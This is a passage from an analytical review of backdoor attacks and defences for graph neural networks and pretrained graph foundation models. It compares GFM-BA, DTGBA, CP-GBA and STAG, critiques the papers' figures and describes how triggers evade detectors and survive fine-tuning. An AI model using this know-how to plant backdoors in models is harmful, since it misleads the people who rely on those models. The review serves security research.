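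Zhu and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to merging, which breaks up the trigger's structure and mixes its features with those of other nodes. On Pubmed, with 30% of nodes kept, merging affected 87% of triggers, while only 3% of the false labels went back to their original class. The explanation fits OGB-arxiv less well. With 70% of nodes kept, merging affected only 2.5% of triggers, yet the average success rate fell from 73% to 50%. In that test, 16% of the false labels went back to their original class, which may account for some of the drop.

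Sparsification is riskier. On OGB-arxiv, it raised UGBA's success rate from 73% to 90%. If Ann in the first example lost one of her two friends but kept a fake account, the fake account would make up more of her neighbourhood, and her average would rise from 6 to 7.7. A surviving trigger can therefore have more influence on what the model learns.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that sparsification leaves the share of poisoned nodes almost unchanged, but their figures conflict. On OGB-arxiv, with 70% of links kept, they report that sparsification cut 83% of triggers off from their nodes and that the share of nodes attached to a trigger rose from 5% to 5.8%. Both figures can be true only if most of the graph's nodes disappeared, which deleting 30% of the links shouldn't cause. Some of the reported increases may also be noise, because GTA's success rate on the full Cora graph is 67% in the coarsening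 results and 85% in the sparsification results, with the same settings.

### Where RIGBD fails

RIGBD's rule for choosing suspects assumes a single target class. EUMC gives each poisoned node a random target class, so the highest-scoring nodes would have a mixture of labels. On Cora, which has seven classes, the rule would stop after one or two suspects on average, even if all 100 poisoned nodes had the highest scores. The scores would still separate poisoned nodes from clean ones, so a defender could probably choose suspects by looking for a gap in the scores instead. The defender would then have to train against each suspect's own target class.

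RIGBD might also mistake clean nodes for poisoned ones on heterophilic graphs, where linked nodes tend to differ and randomly removing a neighbour can change a clean node's prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Wisconsin, Cornell and Texas, three networks of web pages with only about 200 nodes each. Among nodes with two links, the average score on Texas was 1.48 for clean nodes and 4.10 for poisoned ones, compared with 0.66 and 12.70 on Cora. The gap was much narrower on Texas but still wide enough for the defence to work. With 20 poisoned nodes, DPGBA's success rate fell from over 92% to less than 4% on all three graphs. However, detection was less precise, and 30% of the suspects on Texas were clean.

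RIGBD mostly fails against attacks that add no links. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it against SPEAR, which changes a few of a node's own features. SPEAR still succeeded 62.28% of the time on Cora and 89.95% to 99.99% on Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Ding and colleagues had also found that SPEAR survives RIGBD. Deleting links can't remove a trigger in a node's own features, and Pan and colleagues found that deleting links affected SPEAR's poisoned nodes much as it affected clean ones.

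### Comparing a node with its neighbourhood

Pan and colleagues responded with CoGBD, a defence that goes back to examining features. It relies on the idea that a trigger makes a node fit its neighbourhood less well, whether the attacker attaches the trigger or writes it into the node. They measure this fit by feature-based homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours.

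Ann's features are (2, 4, 4) and her friends' average is (2, 3, 7), so their cosine similarity is 0.93. If the attacker links her to a fake account with features (18, 0, 0), the average becomes (7.3, 2, 4.7) and the similarity falls to 0.77. If the attacker instead edits Ann's own features to (12, 4, 4), the similarity falls to 0.61.

On OGB-arxiv, the average similarity was 0.83 for clean nodes, 0.71 for nodes poisoned by UGBA, 0.53 for DPGBA and 0.09 for SPEAR. On Flickr, however, it was 0.31 for SPEAR's poisoned nodes and 0.32 for clean ones, so this measure alone could hardly separate them.

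CoGBD therefore combines three errors:

1. The defender trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph to rebuild each node's features $x_i$ and the combined features of its neighbours $m_i$.
2. The defender scores each node by

$$e_i = \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert m_i - \hat{m}_i \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x_i - \hat{m}_i \rVert^2$$

   where $\hat{x}_i$ and $\hat{m}_i$ are the rebuilt versions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The last term is large when a node's features differ from what its neighbourhood would normally suggest.
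3. The 3% of nodes with the largest errors become suspects. The defender cuts every link of the unlabelled suspects, which may be trigger nodes.
4. The defender trains a new model against the labels of the labelled suspects, much as RIGBD does, but gives each node a weight based on its error.

The printed formula for these weights gives the lowest suspicion to the nodes with the largest errors. This contradicts the explanation next to it, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign.

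The table gives attack success rates under RIGBD and then CoGBD:

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 9.74 / 0.00% | 2.30 / 0.89% | 0.00 / 0.00% | 0.00 / 0.00% |
| UGBA | 13.21 / 0.00% | 11.76 / 1.12% | 0.00 / 0.00% | 0.00 / 2.88% |
| DPGBA | 12.40 / 0.00% | 1.61 / 0.00% | 9.81 / 0.00% | 0.02 / 0.06% |
| SPEAR | 62.28 / 0.00% | 89.95 / 7.27% | 99.99 / 0.00% | 96.61 / 0.00% |

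CoGBD lowered accuracy on clean graphs by at most 0.8 points. RIGBD did worse against the first three attacks here than in its own paper, though both papers used the same budgets and trigger size on these four datasets. A success rate of 13% on Cora is still no higher than random guessing would give.

The papers disagree much more about Prune. Pan and colleagues found that it reduced DPGBA's success rate to 0.16% on OGB-arxiv, while Zhang and colleagues report 90.47%. The higher figure probably comes from the version of DPGBA with an added similarity loss, which Zhang and Dai used in their own pruning test.

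Each part of CoGBD's score catches different triggers. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA succeeded 56% of the time when the score lacked the term for a node's own features, and DPGBA succeeded nearly 80% of the time when the score lacked either neighbourhood term. SPEAR succeeded less than 1% of the time with every version of the score, so it was the easiest of the three to stop on that graph.

Treating a fixed 3% of the training graph as suspects causes some of the same problems as the fixed share did for OD. On OGB-arxiv, 3% is about 4,100 nodes. SPEAR adds no trigger nodes, so if it poisons 565 nodes, at least 86% of the suspects must be clean. On Cora, 3% is about 70 nodes, fewer than half of the 160 poisoned and trigger nodes in an attack with 40 three-node triggers. CoGBD still reduced the success rate of all three of these attacks to zero on Cora, which again suggests that training against some of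 the triggers weakens the rest.

Detection can become less complete as the attack budget grows. When Pan and colleagues increased UGBA's budget on OGB-arxiv from 113 to 1,017 nodes, the share of poisoned nodes that CoGBD found fell from 80% to 59%, but the attack's success rate rose only from 3.55% to 5.41%.

Pan and colleagues also present a theorem that any effective backdoor lowers the average feature-based homophily of poisoned nodes. But the proof assumes most of this conclusion. For attacks that add links, it assumes that the new neighbours make a node fit its neighbourhood less well. For attacks that change features, it assumes that moving a node towards the target class moves it away from its neighbours, and that the attacker has no reason to make any other change that would improve the fit.

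An attacker who knew about CoGBD would have that reason. UGBA's similarity loss already brought its trigger nodes to an average of 0.80 on OGB-arxiv, close to the 0.83 of clean nodes, although the nodes they were attached to still stood out. The assumption about direction may also fail for a clean-label attack such as CGBA, because making its poisoned nodes more like their neighbours can make them more typical of the target class.

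## Does the trade-off change when the victim is a pretrained graph model?

In most of the attacks so far, the victim trains its own GNN on one graph, so the attacker can affect the model only through that graph. With a graph foundation model, developers pretrain the model on many graphs, often from different fields, and each user then adapts it to their own graph with little data. Because users download most of the model instead of training it, an attacker can tamper with the download. GTA, in its original form, was an early example of this kind of attack.

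### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompt tuning

Pretraining needs no labels. The developers might train the model to predict hidden links. They might also use contrastive learning, which alters each node's neighbourhood in two ways and trains the model to give both versions similar representations. Pretraining produces an encoder, a GNN that turns a node and its surroundings into a list of numbers called an embedding.

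Users can adapt the encoder by fine-tuning, which continues the training and changes the weights, or by prompt tuning, which leaves the weights alone and learns a small addition to the input. In the simplest version, the user adds one list of numbers, the prompt, to every node's features. A prompt of (1, −1, 0) would change Ann's features from (2, 4, 4) to (3, 3, 4) before they entered the encoder. The user trains the prompt to separate their classes as well as possible, and a handful of labels is enough because a prompt has so few numbers. Many experiments use five labelled nodes per class, which is 35 on Cora.

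Some foundation models for graphs whose nodes contain text also include a language model. GraphCLIP, for example, embeds a sentence describing each class, such as "This text belongs to malicious accounts", and assigns each node to the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the node's embedding.

### What the attacker needs

Four recent attacks require different kinds of access. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (AAAI 2026) presents GFM-BA, in which the attacker releases the encoder. In DTGBA, from *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*, the attacker publishes a prompt for others to download. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* introduces CP-GBA, in which the attacker poisons a graph without knowing how the victim will train on it. *Trojaning the Alignment* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026)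 describes STAG, in which the attacker poisons a public graph and supplies the language model that processes its text.

| Attack | What the user gets from the attacker | What else the attacker needs | Poisoned nodes in the user's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFM-BA | An encoder | Feedback on trial attacks | None |
| DTGBA | A prompt | The encoder's weights and the texts of the test nodes | None |
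| CP-GBA | Poisoned graph data | Part of the training data | Yes |
| STAG | Poisoned graph data and a text encoder | Nothing from the victim's own model | Yes |

For GFM-BA and DTGBA, the usual attack budget is therefore zero, and the main limit is the size of the trigger at test time. But robustness now also includes what these papers call persistence, which is whether the attack still works after the user has adapted the model. A user who fine-tunes only to improve accuracy could remove a backdoor without suspecting one.

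### GFM-BA: triggers for an unmodified encoder

An attacker who releases an encoder can't know which classes its users will define. GFM-BA therefore aims its triggers at chosen points among the embeddings, called prototypes, and finds out later which class each point belongs to:

1. The attacker computes embeddings for the nodes in the pretraining graphs and picks 500 of them as prototypes. The method, farthest point sampling, repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. Given points at 0, 1, 5 and 10 on a line and starting from 0, it would pick 10 and then 5. Spreading the prototypes out makes them more likely to cover every class.
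2. A trigger generator takes a target node's features and a prototype, and outputs one feature vector. The attacker gives this vector to three fake nodes that are all linked to one another. The generator's training rewards triggers that move the target's embedding towards the prototype and that have a high cosine similarity to the target's features.
3. Once the user's model is running, the attacker tries triggers for different prototypes and watches the results. In a ranking of papers, for example, a public leaderboard would show the effect. When a prototype produces the desired class, the attacker keeps using it.

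The paper says a few trial queries are enough but gives no number. If the prototypes were spread evenly over ten classes, the attacker would need ten tries on average, which means adding 30 fake nodes to a live graph before the real attack begins.

GFM-BA doesn't change the encoder's weights. It finds triggers that an honestly trained encoder already responds to, much as Chen and colleagues did with their single trigger node. Clean accuracy therefore can't suffer, and a user who inspected the encoder would find nothing wrong. The paper assumes that the attacker controls the pretraining, but the method only requires read access to the weights and the pretraining graphs. Anyone with that access could attack an honest developer's model, so checking who released the model doesn't protect against this attack.

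This also makes "backdoor" a doubtful name for GFM-BA, which manipulates only test inputs, as an evasion attack does. The paper criticises an earlier attack, CrossBA, as amounting to an evasion attack because it can't choose the resulting class, even though CrossBA tampers with the encoder.

To survive fine-tuning, GFM-BA tries to make its triggers depend on weights that fine-tuning barely changes. In a preliminary test with a two-layer GCN, most weights hardly moved and a few moved a lot. The attacker can't observe a future user's fine-tuning, so they blend pairs of pretraining graphs to imitate unfamiliar data and score each weight $\theta_k$ by

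$$I(\theta_k) = \left(g_k\theta_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_k H_k \Theta\right)^2$$

where $g_k$ is the slope of the pretraining loss with respect to that weight, $H_k$ is the matching row of second derivatives, and $\Theta$ is the list of all weights. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were removed. The attacker adds random noise to the highest-scoring weights, makes five such noisy versions of the encoder, and trains the generator with an extra loss:

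$$\mathcal{L}_{per} = \text{Var}(L_1, \dots, L_5) + \text{Mean}(L_1, \dots, L_5)$$

Here $L_j$, the attack loss on version $j$, is minus the cosine similarity between the triggered node's embedding and the prototype. Suppose one trigger reaches a similarity of 0.9 on every version, and another reaches 1.0 on four versions and 0.5 on the fifth. Both average 0.9, but the second has a variance of 0.04, so the generator learns to favor the first. The paper calls this anchoring the backdoor in insensitive parameters, although the attacker does not modify them. The noise only leads the generator to avoid triggers that rely on sensitive parameters.

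The table shows attack success rates before and after fine-tuning for two foundation models, SAMGPT and MDGPT. Photo and Computers are graphs linking Amazon products that customers often buy together.

| Model and dataset | CrossBA, before / after | GFM-BA, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| SAMGPT, Cora | 95.2 / 90.5% | 100.0 / 98.7% |
| SAMGPT, Photo | 96.8 / 87.4% | 100.0 / 96.0% |
| SAMGPT, Computers | 92.0 / 91.4% | 100.0 / 98.6% |
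| MDGPT, Cora | 95.1 / 93.8% | 100.0 / 99.3% |
| MDGPT, Photo | 82.6 / 78.0% | 98.4 / 97.8% |
| MDGPT, Computers | 82.0 / 79.6% | 99.2 / 98.4% |

Fine-tuning lowered GFM-BA's success rate by at most four points. But CrossBA, which has no protection of this kind, lost less than five points in all but one case, so this fine-tuning was too mild to be a strong test of the anchoring. These figures also count an attack as successful if triggered nodes land in any one fixed class, even one the attacker didn't want. When the attacker had to reach a chosen class, GFM-BA succeeded 78.5% to 100% of the time without fine-tuning, but the paper didn't report this harder test after fine-tuning. An attacker could probably repeat the trial queries after the user had adapted the model, and this might matter more than the anchoring.

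GFM-BA's lead over other attacks is largest when the attacker chooses the class, but this comparison is little evidence about the triggers, because each baseline's chosen-class rate is its arbitrary-class rate divided by the number of classes. On Cora with the GCOPE model, for example, CrossBA's rate is 100% for an arbitrary class and one seventh of that, 14.29%, for a chosen one. The division reflects the chance that the baseline's fixed class happens to be the one the attacker wants.

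After pruning, GFM-BA still reached an arbitrary class 81% to 100% of the time. However, the defender removed only links with a similarity below 0.1, and a threshold fitted to each dataset might have removed more triggers. The paper also has no test against outlier detection, and GFM-BA's triggers could be outliers like UGBA's because its concealment loss uses only cosine similarity.

### DTGBA: a backdoor in the prompt

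DTGBA's attacker trains a malicious prompt for the encoder without changing the encoder itself. The user gets the encoder from a trusted source and the prompt from an open platform, where checks may be minimal. Like TAGBD's attacker, this one can edit text but not the features that the model computes from it.

The trigger has two parts. First, a large language model slightly rewrites the target node's text so that it leans towards the target class. Second, the attacker adds one or three trigger nodes, only one of which links to the target. Their texts come from a pool sampled from the graph, and a small network learns which texts to choose and how to connect the trigger nodes. With a single trigger node whose text comes from an existing node, this second part amounts to adding one link between two real nodes.

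Most of the dual-trigger attack's effect comes from the links. Adding the rewritten text to the link trigger raised the success rate by at most 1.7 points on Cora and 4.0 on CiteSeer, and some versions of the rewriting lowered it on Cora. A text classifier assigned at most 39% of the rewritten texts to the target class on Cora and at most 15% on CiteSeer.

The attacker trains the prompt $p$ to minimise

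$$\mathcal{L}_{clean}(p) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{bkd}(p)$$

where the first loss measures errors on clean nodes and the second is large when triggered nodes miss the target class. Each is an average, so $\lambda$, not the number of poisoned samples, determines how much weight the backdoor gets. The user receives only the finished prompt and has no poisoned nodes or false labels to audit.

Trigger size still matters, as these success rates for the five-shot setting show:

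| Dataset | Three trigger nodes | One trigger node |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 94.4% | 84.4% |
| CiteSeer | 93.9% | 79.1% |
| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | 86.1% | 77.6% |
| History (books) | 98.3% | 72.0% |

The smaller trigger explains only part of the drop. On every dataset, the attacker also used a lower $\lambda$ with the one-node trigger, to keep clean accuracy close to that of a prompt without a backdoor. The attacker therefore gave up attack success to hide both the trigger and the damage to clean accuracy.

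To prepare for the user's adaptation, a variant called DTGBA++ adds random noise to the prompt during training, much as GFM-BA adds noise to weights, and removes random nodes and links from the training graphs. The table gives success rates with the strongest noise tested. For the last column, the user fine-tuned the prompt on ten clean labelled nodes per class.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Prune | Fine-tuned prompt |
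|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | UGBA | 68.9% | 68.2% | 16.2% |
| Cora | DTGBA | 92.9% | 94.5% | 55.7% |
| Cora | DTGBA++ | 98.6% | 99.0% | 72.8% |
| CiteSeer | UGBA | 66.9% | 64.2% | 4.6% |
| CiteSeer | DTGBA | 95.3% | 91.5% | 49.9% |
| CiteSeer | DTGBA++ | 99.7% | 93.7% | 89.5% |

UGBA is weaker than usual here because its attacker couldn't optimise the trigger's features. Pruning barely affected DTGBA's success, although on Cora it lowered the poisoned model's clean accuracy from 68.0% to 59.9%. Fine-tuning was far more effective. On Cora, fine-tuning with seventy clean labels cut DTGBA's success by about 37 points. It also raised accuracy to 73.7%, compared with 70.8% for an unpoisoned prompt without fine-tuning, so a user would have good reason to fine-tune even without fearing an attack.

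GFM-BA lost at most four points, much less than DTGBA, but the users in the two experiments updated different components. DTGBA stores its backdoor in the prompt, which its user retrains. GFM-BA's triggers rely on what the encoder learned in pretraining, most of which survives mild fine-tuning.

Stronger noise made DTGBA++ more persistent. On CiteSeer, attack success after pruning rose from 85.3% with the weakest noise to 93.7% with the strongest, although *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* reports that stronger noise slightly reduced resistance to pruning. Clean accuracy after pruning fell from 67.9% to 64.1%, so the added persistence came with damage that a user might notice.

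A malicious prompt can also work on data the attacker never had. The attacker trained a prompt on one Twitter bot dataset and tested it on another, and the model assigned 97% to 100% of triggered accounts to the target class, depending on which dataset was used for training. With two classes, random guessing would give 50%. For one of the two training datasets, though, the model's clean accuracy was only 58%, so few users would have deployed it.

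### CP-GBA: reusable triggers for an unknown training method

The attacker in CP-GBA has roughly the same access as an ordinary data poisoner but doesn't know whether the victim will use labels, contrastive learning or a prompt. That choice affects how well older attacks work. On Pubmed, UGBA's success rate was 92.5% against a supervised GAT but 38.2% against a prompt-based model, which is little better than random guessing.

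Instead of generating a trigger for each node, CP-GBA builds a small pool:

1. The attacker samples small subgraphs around nodes of the target class and computes an embedding for each.
2. K-means clustering groups these embeddings, and the attacker keeps one representative subgraph from each group.
3. For each node to be attacked, the attacker picks the trigger whose nodes have the highest average similarity to it, comparing embeddings.
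4. The attacker alternates between training a prompt and classifier on top of a frozen encoder and adjusting the triggers to fool them. A loss like UGBA's keeps the links similar.

The reasoning behind step 4 is that prompts adapt a model to new tasks, so triggers trained alongside them should also transfer. The accompanying theorem is meant to show that some added subgraph can always produce the desired output. But it doesn't limit the size of that subgraph, so it can't explain why success on Cora levelled off at five nodes per trigger.

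The paper counts the number of triggers in the pool as part of the attack budget, and 20 were enough on Cora. But an attacker can attach each trigger to any number of nodes. A small pool may even make the attack harder to conceal. If an attacker poisoned 160 nodes with 20 triggers, each trigger would appear eight times on average, and Liu and colleagues' defence looks for such clusters of near-identical nodes.

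The following success rates are averages over supervised, contrastive and prompt-based victims. Each cell gives the rate with no defence, Prune, OD and RIGBD.

| Dataset | UGBA | DPGBA | CP-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 63 / 47 / 47 / 21% | 44 / 48 / 49 / 22% | 96 / 96 / 96 / 89% |
| Pubmed | 70 / 63 / 69 / 39% | 67 / 68 / 67 / 45% | 96 / 97 / 96 / 90% |
| Facebook | 65 / 77 / 73 / 47% | 48 / 51 / 53 / 39% | 94 / 95 / 95 / 88% |
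| OGB-arxiv | 70 / 66 / 55 / 42% | 73 / 69 / 66 / 60% | 92 / 91 / 91 / 91% |

CP-GBA is clearly the most transferable of the three attacks, but its defence results are hard to interpret. The main text describes OD as a check for unusual distributions, while the appendix describes it as pruning and discarding labels, which is Prune+LD. UGBA survived this defence, which fits the appendix's description better, since real outlier detection usually removed UGBA's triggers at small budgets. CP-GBA may therefore never have been tested against an outlier detector. The appendix also describes RIGBD as filtering out fragile links, whereas Zhang and colleagues' version, which reduced the success of UGBA and DPGBA to almost zero, keeps the links.

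The prompt-based victims were also poor models. Even without an attack, their accuracy was between 28% and 44%, compared with 61% to 85% for supervised models on the same graphs, which makes a success rate near 100% against them less impressive. Some individual results were also worse than the averages. When the victim used contrastive learning on Pubmed, SBA and GTA both had a 100% success rate, but clean accuracy fell from 84% to 20%, presumably because the model assigned every node to the target class.

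The evidence that prompt learning itself makes the triggers transferable is weak. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* compares triggers trained with seven methods, and the best prompt method came first on every dataset. But another prompt method, GPF, came last on Cora, at 73.8%, compared with 83.7% for a supervised GCN. Clean accuracy in the same comparison ranges from about 33% for the prompt methods to 82% for the GCN. The attacker's choice of training method shouldn't change the victim's accuracy that much, so the victims probably differed too.

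### STAG: poisoning the graph and its text encoder

STAG exploits the way models such as GraphCLIP learn. The victim trains a graph encoder to give each node an embedding close to that of the node's text, instead of fitting labels. The text embedding therefore acts much like a label. If an attacker adds a trigger to a node's neighbourhood but leaves its text unchanged, training keeps pulling the node's embedding back towards that of the original text.

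STAG's attacker therefore tampers with both sides:

1. A generator designs trigger nodes that pull a poisoned node's graph embedding towards the average text embedding of the target class, using a surrogate graph encoder.
2. A language model writes five readable texts in the style of the target class for each poisoned node. The attacker gives the trigger nodes the text whose embedding is closest to the designed features.
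3. The attacker inserts a fixed phrase into the poisoned node's own text.
4. The attacker adds a hidden prompt to the text encoder before releasing it. The prompt moves text that contains the phrase towards the triggered graph embeddings and leaves other text roughly where it was.

Lin and colleagues compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ using $\cos(a, b) - \lVert a - b \rVert$. The distance term addresses the weakness that exposed UGBA: cosine similarity ignores vector length. For (1, 0) and (10, 0), the cosine is 1, but the distance of 9 lowers the score to −8.

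The attacker changes no labels, but controlling the text encoder has the same effect as a false label because it determines what the victim will match the poisoned node to. On Cora with GraphCLIP, 97% of poisoned nodes were closer to the target class's text than to their own class's. The share was 6% with only the graph trigger, 5% with only the text trigger and 6% with no attack. STAG therefore depends on the additional access, since poisoning the graph alone had no effect.

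STAG succeeded at least 92.4% of the time across four datasets and three foundation models. Removing either concealment loss left the success rate about the same when no defence was used. Keeping both made the triggers much less conspicuous. The trigger texts had a perplexity of 58.4, compared with 53.4 for clean text, and the average number of links per node in the surrounding subgraph changed by 0.66 instead of 4.39. However, the method gives every node in a trigger the same text. Eight neighbours with identical descriptions would be easy to spot, but perplexity can't detect the repetition because it is calculated separately for each text.

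The budget is much larger than in attacks on ordinary node classification. By default, the attacker uses eight nodes per trigger and a poison rate of 40%. The attacker chooses the poisoned nodes from the labelled training nodes, and 60% of each dataset is used for training. If the rate applies to all of those nodes, the attacker poisons about 650 nodes on Cora, compared with ten in UGBA, and adds 5,200 trigger nodes, almost twice the number in the original graph.

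Lin and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 10% to 100% on Cora and CiteSeer. Attack success was already high at 10%, which would be about 160 nodes on Cora, and rose with the rate. It also rose as triggers grew from one node to 15, while clean accuracy stayed within five points.

These rates aren't comparable to UGBA's node counts because poisoned nodes have different roles in the two attacks. In UGBA, they carry false labels, and the model has to learn the whole association between trigger and target label from them. In STAG, they carry a trigger and a phrase, and the tampered encoder supplies the phrase's meaning. It is also unclear what STAG's rate measures. At 100%, the victim would have no clean nodes from which to learn how normal text and graphs match, yet clean accuracy held up. Either the rate refers to a smaller set of nodes, or the victim had learned the normal match elsewhere.

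The large budget also weakens the evidence from the defence tests. STAG kept at least 95.2% success on average against Prune and two kinds of outlier detection. One detector removed the most unusual 3% of nodes, which would be about 200 on the poisoned Cora graph. Even if it had removed only trigger nodes, about 96% of them would have remained. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether STAG survives fine-tuning.

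### Access in place of budget

Of the three aims, only a small budget became clearly easier to achieve, and only when the attacker could work outside the user's training data. GFM-BA and DTGBA need no poisoned nodes in that data, so a label audit, which would threaten a large conventional attack, would find nothing. Instead, the GFM-BA attacker must read the encoder and test triggers on the live system, while the DTGBA attacker needs the user to install a prompt. The STAG attacker has even more access but still poisons heavily, and CP-GBA's results don't establish how few poisoned nodes it needs.

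Concealment became easier during training for the same reason, but not at test time, when the attacker still has to attach a visible trigger to each target. Neither GFM-BA nor DTGBA has been tested against outlier detection. DTGBA is more likely to evade it because its trigger nodes use real texts.

Robustness is harder to achieve in at least one respect when the victim is a pretrained model, because the backdoor must also survive the user's adaptation. Adaptation alone, with no more than 70 clean labels, removed roughly 40% to 50% of DTGBA's success. DTGBA++ recovered much of the loss on CiteSeer but less on Cora. GFM-BA lost little, but this has so far been shown only under mild fine-tuning and when any fixed class counted as a success.

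## Can the budgets and success rates in different papers be compared?

Budgets and success rates in different papers often can't be compared, even when the dataset, the victim's architecture and the trigger size are the same. With GraphSAGE as the victim on OGB-arxiv, Dai and colleagues measured a success rate of 94.8% for GTA with 2,400 poisoned nodes, while Zhang and Dai report 99.6% with 565. Some other difference between the set-ups must have outweighed the budget, since the second attack succeeded more often with less than a quarter of the poisoned nodes. A difference in budget between two papers may therefore be weak evidence about the attacks themselves.

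### Why the budget grew

The UGBA, DPGBA and RIGBD papers should be among the easiest to compare, because overlapping teams at Pennsylvania State University wrote them and the later two largely follow the first one's protocol. Even so, they differ in several ways:

| | UGBA | DPGBA | RIGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned nodes, Cora | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Poisoned nodes, Pubmed | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Poisoned nodes, Flickr | 80 | 160 | 160 |
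| Poisoned nodes, OGB-arxiv | 160 | 565 | 565 |
| Trigger size, at most | 3 nodes | 3 nodes | 3 nodes |
| Labelled nodes | 10% | 10% | Not stated |
| Defence threshold | Prune: about 10% of links | OD: 3% of nodes; Prune: about 10% of links | RIGBD: set from the ranked scores |
| Victim in the main results | Average of three architectures | Average of three architectures | GCN |

The budget on OGB-arxiv rose from 160 to 565 nodes when the attack also had to evade outlier detection (OD). The attack may have needed the extra nodes because concealment weakened its triggers.

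However, Zhang and Dai kept UGBA's budgets on Cora and Pubmed, where DPGBA also had to evade outlier detection and still succeeded more than 90% of the time. On OGB-arxiv they gave every attack 565 nodes, including GTA, which isn't designed to evade detection. They don't explain the number or report how well DPGBA does with UGBA's 160. DPGBA picks its nodes at random, while UGBA uses clustering, so some of the extra budget may make up for the lack of clustering. Or they may have wanted to use a similar proportion of each graph, since 565 nodes are 0.33% of OGB-arxiv and ten are 0.37% of Cora, although their budgets on Pubmed and Flickr are only about 0.2%.

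Concealment is an even less likely reason for the rise from 10 to 40 poisoned nodes on Cora. That increase came in the RIGBD paper, which proposes a defence and gives GTA, UGBA and DPGBA the same budget. All three attacks had already worked on Cora with ten nodes. A larger budget makes detection easier to measure, because each poisoned node the defender finds adds 2.5 percentage points to recall instead of ten.

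### Which total to divide by

The 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv are 0.09% of the graph but a larger share of the labelled nodes, from which a model learns its classes. Only a tenth of the nodes have labels. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Zhang and Dai make clear whether that is a tenth of the whole graph or of the 80% they use for training, so the ranges below cover both readings. The last column compares the number of false labels with the number of genuine labels in an average-sized class.

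| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | Share of all nodes | Compared with all genuine labels | Compared with one class's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 0.37% | 3.7–4.6% | 26–32% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 0.20% | 2.0–2.5% | 6–8% |
| Flickr | 80 | 0.09% | 0.9–1.1% | 6–8% |
| Flickr | 160 | 0.18% | 1.8–2.2% | 13–16% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 0.09% | 0.9–1.2% | 38–47% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 0.33% | 3.3–4.2% | 133–167% |

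The total against which a budget is measured can reverse a comparison. As a share of all nodes, UGBA's budget on OGB-arxiv is a quarter of its budget on Cora. Relative to one class, it is larger than on Cora, because OGB-arxiv divides its labels among 40 classes. With 565 poisoned nodes, an average target class would have more false labels than genuine ones.

These class figures are rough, since real classes vary in size. Dai and colleagues always used the dataset's first class as the target, so their results don't show whether a small class is easier to attack than a large one.

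The share of nodes labelled in RIGBD's experiments is unknown. If it was again 10%, the 40 false labels on Cora would equal 15% to 18% of the genuine ones, making the attack much larger than the ten-node attacks in the earlier papers.

The totals are useful for different purposes. The number of poisoned nodes multiplied by the trigger size measures the attacker's work before training. The share of labels that are poisoned determines how likely a random audit is to find a false one, and comparing the number of poisoned nodes with the size of one class shows whether that class would look suspiciously large. The share of all nodes is the smallest number but the least useful for these purposes. Some papers on attacks against pretrained models report only a poison rate, so readers have to guess the total.

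### The cost of triggers after training

At three nodes per trigger, 160 poisoned nodes require 480 injected nodes, and 565 require 1,695. After training, the attacker needs a new trigger for every target, and these triggers aren't included in the attack budget. Dai and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset as targets. On OGB-arxiv, that is about 16,900 nodes, which would require about 50,800 trigger nodes, over a hundred times the 480 injected for training.

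An attacker could not hide an attack on that scale. The test portion of OGB-arxiv has about 33,900 nodes, so the triggers would make up 60% of the enlarged test graph if they were all attached at once. The experiments use many targets to estimate the success rate precisely, but an attacker might want only a few. A fraudster with one account to protect would inject 480 nodes before training and three afterwards. If all triggers are the same size, the attacker has to inject more nodes after training than before it once there are more than 160 targets.

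The risk of discovery also grows with the number of triggers. Suppose a monitoring team has a 0.1% chance of recognising any single trigger, independently of the others. Its chance of recognising at least one is 15% for the 160 triggers in the training graph, 1% for ten later targets, 63% for 1,000 targets, and almost 100% for 16,900.

Concealment in training is therefore the right thing to measure if the attacker has a few valuable targets, but concealment at test time matters more if the attacker plans to use the backdoor thousands of times. False labels appear only in the training data, though a defender can still audit those data later. A trigger added after training has no false label, but a defender who recognises one can compare other nodes with it.

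Trigger size deserves more attention for the same reason. UGBA worked as well with two-node triggers as with three-node ones, and an attack on a tenth of the graph's nodes would need about 16,900 fewer injected nodes with the smaller triggers.

Published results rarely separate a defence's effect during training from its effect during testing. Zhang and Dai, for example, apply OD at both stages and report a single success rate. If an attack fails under this defence, the model may never have learned the trigger, or the detector may have removed the trigger during testing. Zhang and colleagues leave test-stage defences to future work.

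### Differences between and within papers

GTA's results on OGB-arxiv depend a lot on the experimental set-up. None of these tests used a defence, and every trigger had at most three nodes.

| Source of the figures | Poisoned nodes | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA, main results | 160 | 75.2% | 55.5% | 94.3% |
| DPGBA | 565 | 83.6% | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| RIGBD | 565 | 75.3% | 93.7% | Out of memory |
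| UGBA, budget test | 2,400 | – | 94.8% | – |

The two results for GraphSAGE with 565 nodes differ by six points, and both are close to or above the result with 2,400. Differences in setup could explain this without either paper being wrong. Dai and colleagues used 32 hidden units per layer and updated the surrogate five times for each update of the generator, while Zhang and Dai used 256 hidden units and updated the surrogate once. A larger network may learn triggers more easily, though neither paper tested this. Both papers tuned every attack on validation data, so GTA's settings may also have differed between them.

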